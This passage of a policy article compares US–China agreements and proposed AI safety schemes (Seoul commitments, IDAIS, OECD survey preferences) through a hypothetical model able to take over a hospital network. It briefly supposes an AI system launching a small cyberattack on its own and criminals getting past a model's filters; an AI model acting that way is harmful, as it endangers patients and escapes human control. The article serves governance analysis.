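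Neither government has endorsed the proposals. But in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version might allow an AI system to carry out a small cyberattack alone, and Jiang fears that a larger conflict could begin that way. The agreement builds on a narrower promise from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

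### What governments have agreed so far

| Measure | Who supports it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Both governments | Agreed; the first exchange took place in September |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed in principle; no public rules for using it |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Agreed in November; scope unclear |
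| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expected it | No published arrangement |
| Ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems | Jiang; Sisson has a similar proposal | Proposed by experts |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Proposed by an expert |
| Model registration, tripwires and contingency plans | IDAIS | Proposed by scientists |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN members | Meetings have begun; no duty to warn |

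The agreements between the two governments are mostly about talking to each other after something happens. They don't oblige developers to do anything or set a level of capability at which one government must warn the other. A notification system is still worth having because it could prevent a war, but it is more a way to respond to incidents than to detect rising risk beforehand.

### One model under three schemes

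A single case can show how the main proposals differ. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can take over a simulated hospital network in at least 10% of attempts. Its new, unreleased model succeeds in 30%. The developer has filters that block most requests for help with cyberattacks, and believes they are good enough to go ahead.

The average answers of the OECD's respondents to each question together form something like a scheme, though the respondents never designed one. The table compares this scheme with the Seoul commitments and the IDAIS design.

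| | OECD respondents' preferences | Seoul commitments | IDAIS design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the one-in-ten level? | A panel | The developer | Not specified, but scientists would first agree on the red lines |
| Who confirms the result? | Preferably an accredited third party | The developer, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Independent auditors |
| Who has to know? | The board, a public body, the government and the public | The public, except for sensitive details | The national authority |
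| Who judges the filters? | Unclear | The developer | Independent experts, if the government requires their approval |
| What if the filters are inadequate? | The developer pauses | The developer does not develop or deploy the model | The developer may not continue training or deploy |

As written, the Seoul commitments are as strict as the others in the last row. They differ in the row above. The developer thinks its filters are adequate, so under the Seoul commitments it can release the model this week, provided the remaining risk is below its own limit. Under the IDAIS design, it might have to wait months while experts read its safety case, which they might reject. Under the respondents' preferences, a public body would be told but would have no clear power to block the release.

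The result changes if regulators treat the same ability as a red line. A model that can take over a hospital's network by itself can plausibly cause serious losses, which the Beijing statement prohibits. Respondents favoured a pause in that case, and the quality of the filters would no longer matter. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent, so the developer could still go ahead.

Outside checks are valuable even when developers report their results honestly. Suppose the developer's first test had used poor prompts and the model had failed all ten attempts. Under the Seoul commitments, the company could report in good faith that the model was below the threshold, and no outsider would be obliged to test it again. An accredited third party or the independent auditors in the IDAIS design might find the better prompts if they had enough time and access.

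Finally, suppose the company releases the model and, three weeks later, criminals learn to get past the filters. Under the IDAIS design, automatic checks might shut the model down, because its safety case depended on the filters working. Respondents moderately supported using capability thresholds to decide whether to withdraw a model already in use (0.71). Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would follow whatever process it had written for itself.

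If the criminals then attacked a hospital in Shanghai, the US government could use the new channel to tell China's government that it was not responsible. The developer would first have to tell US officials about the attack.
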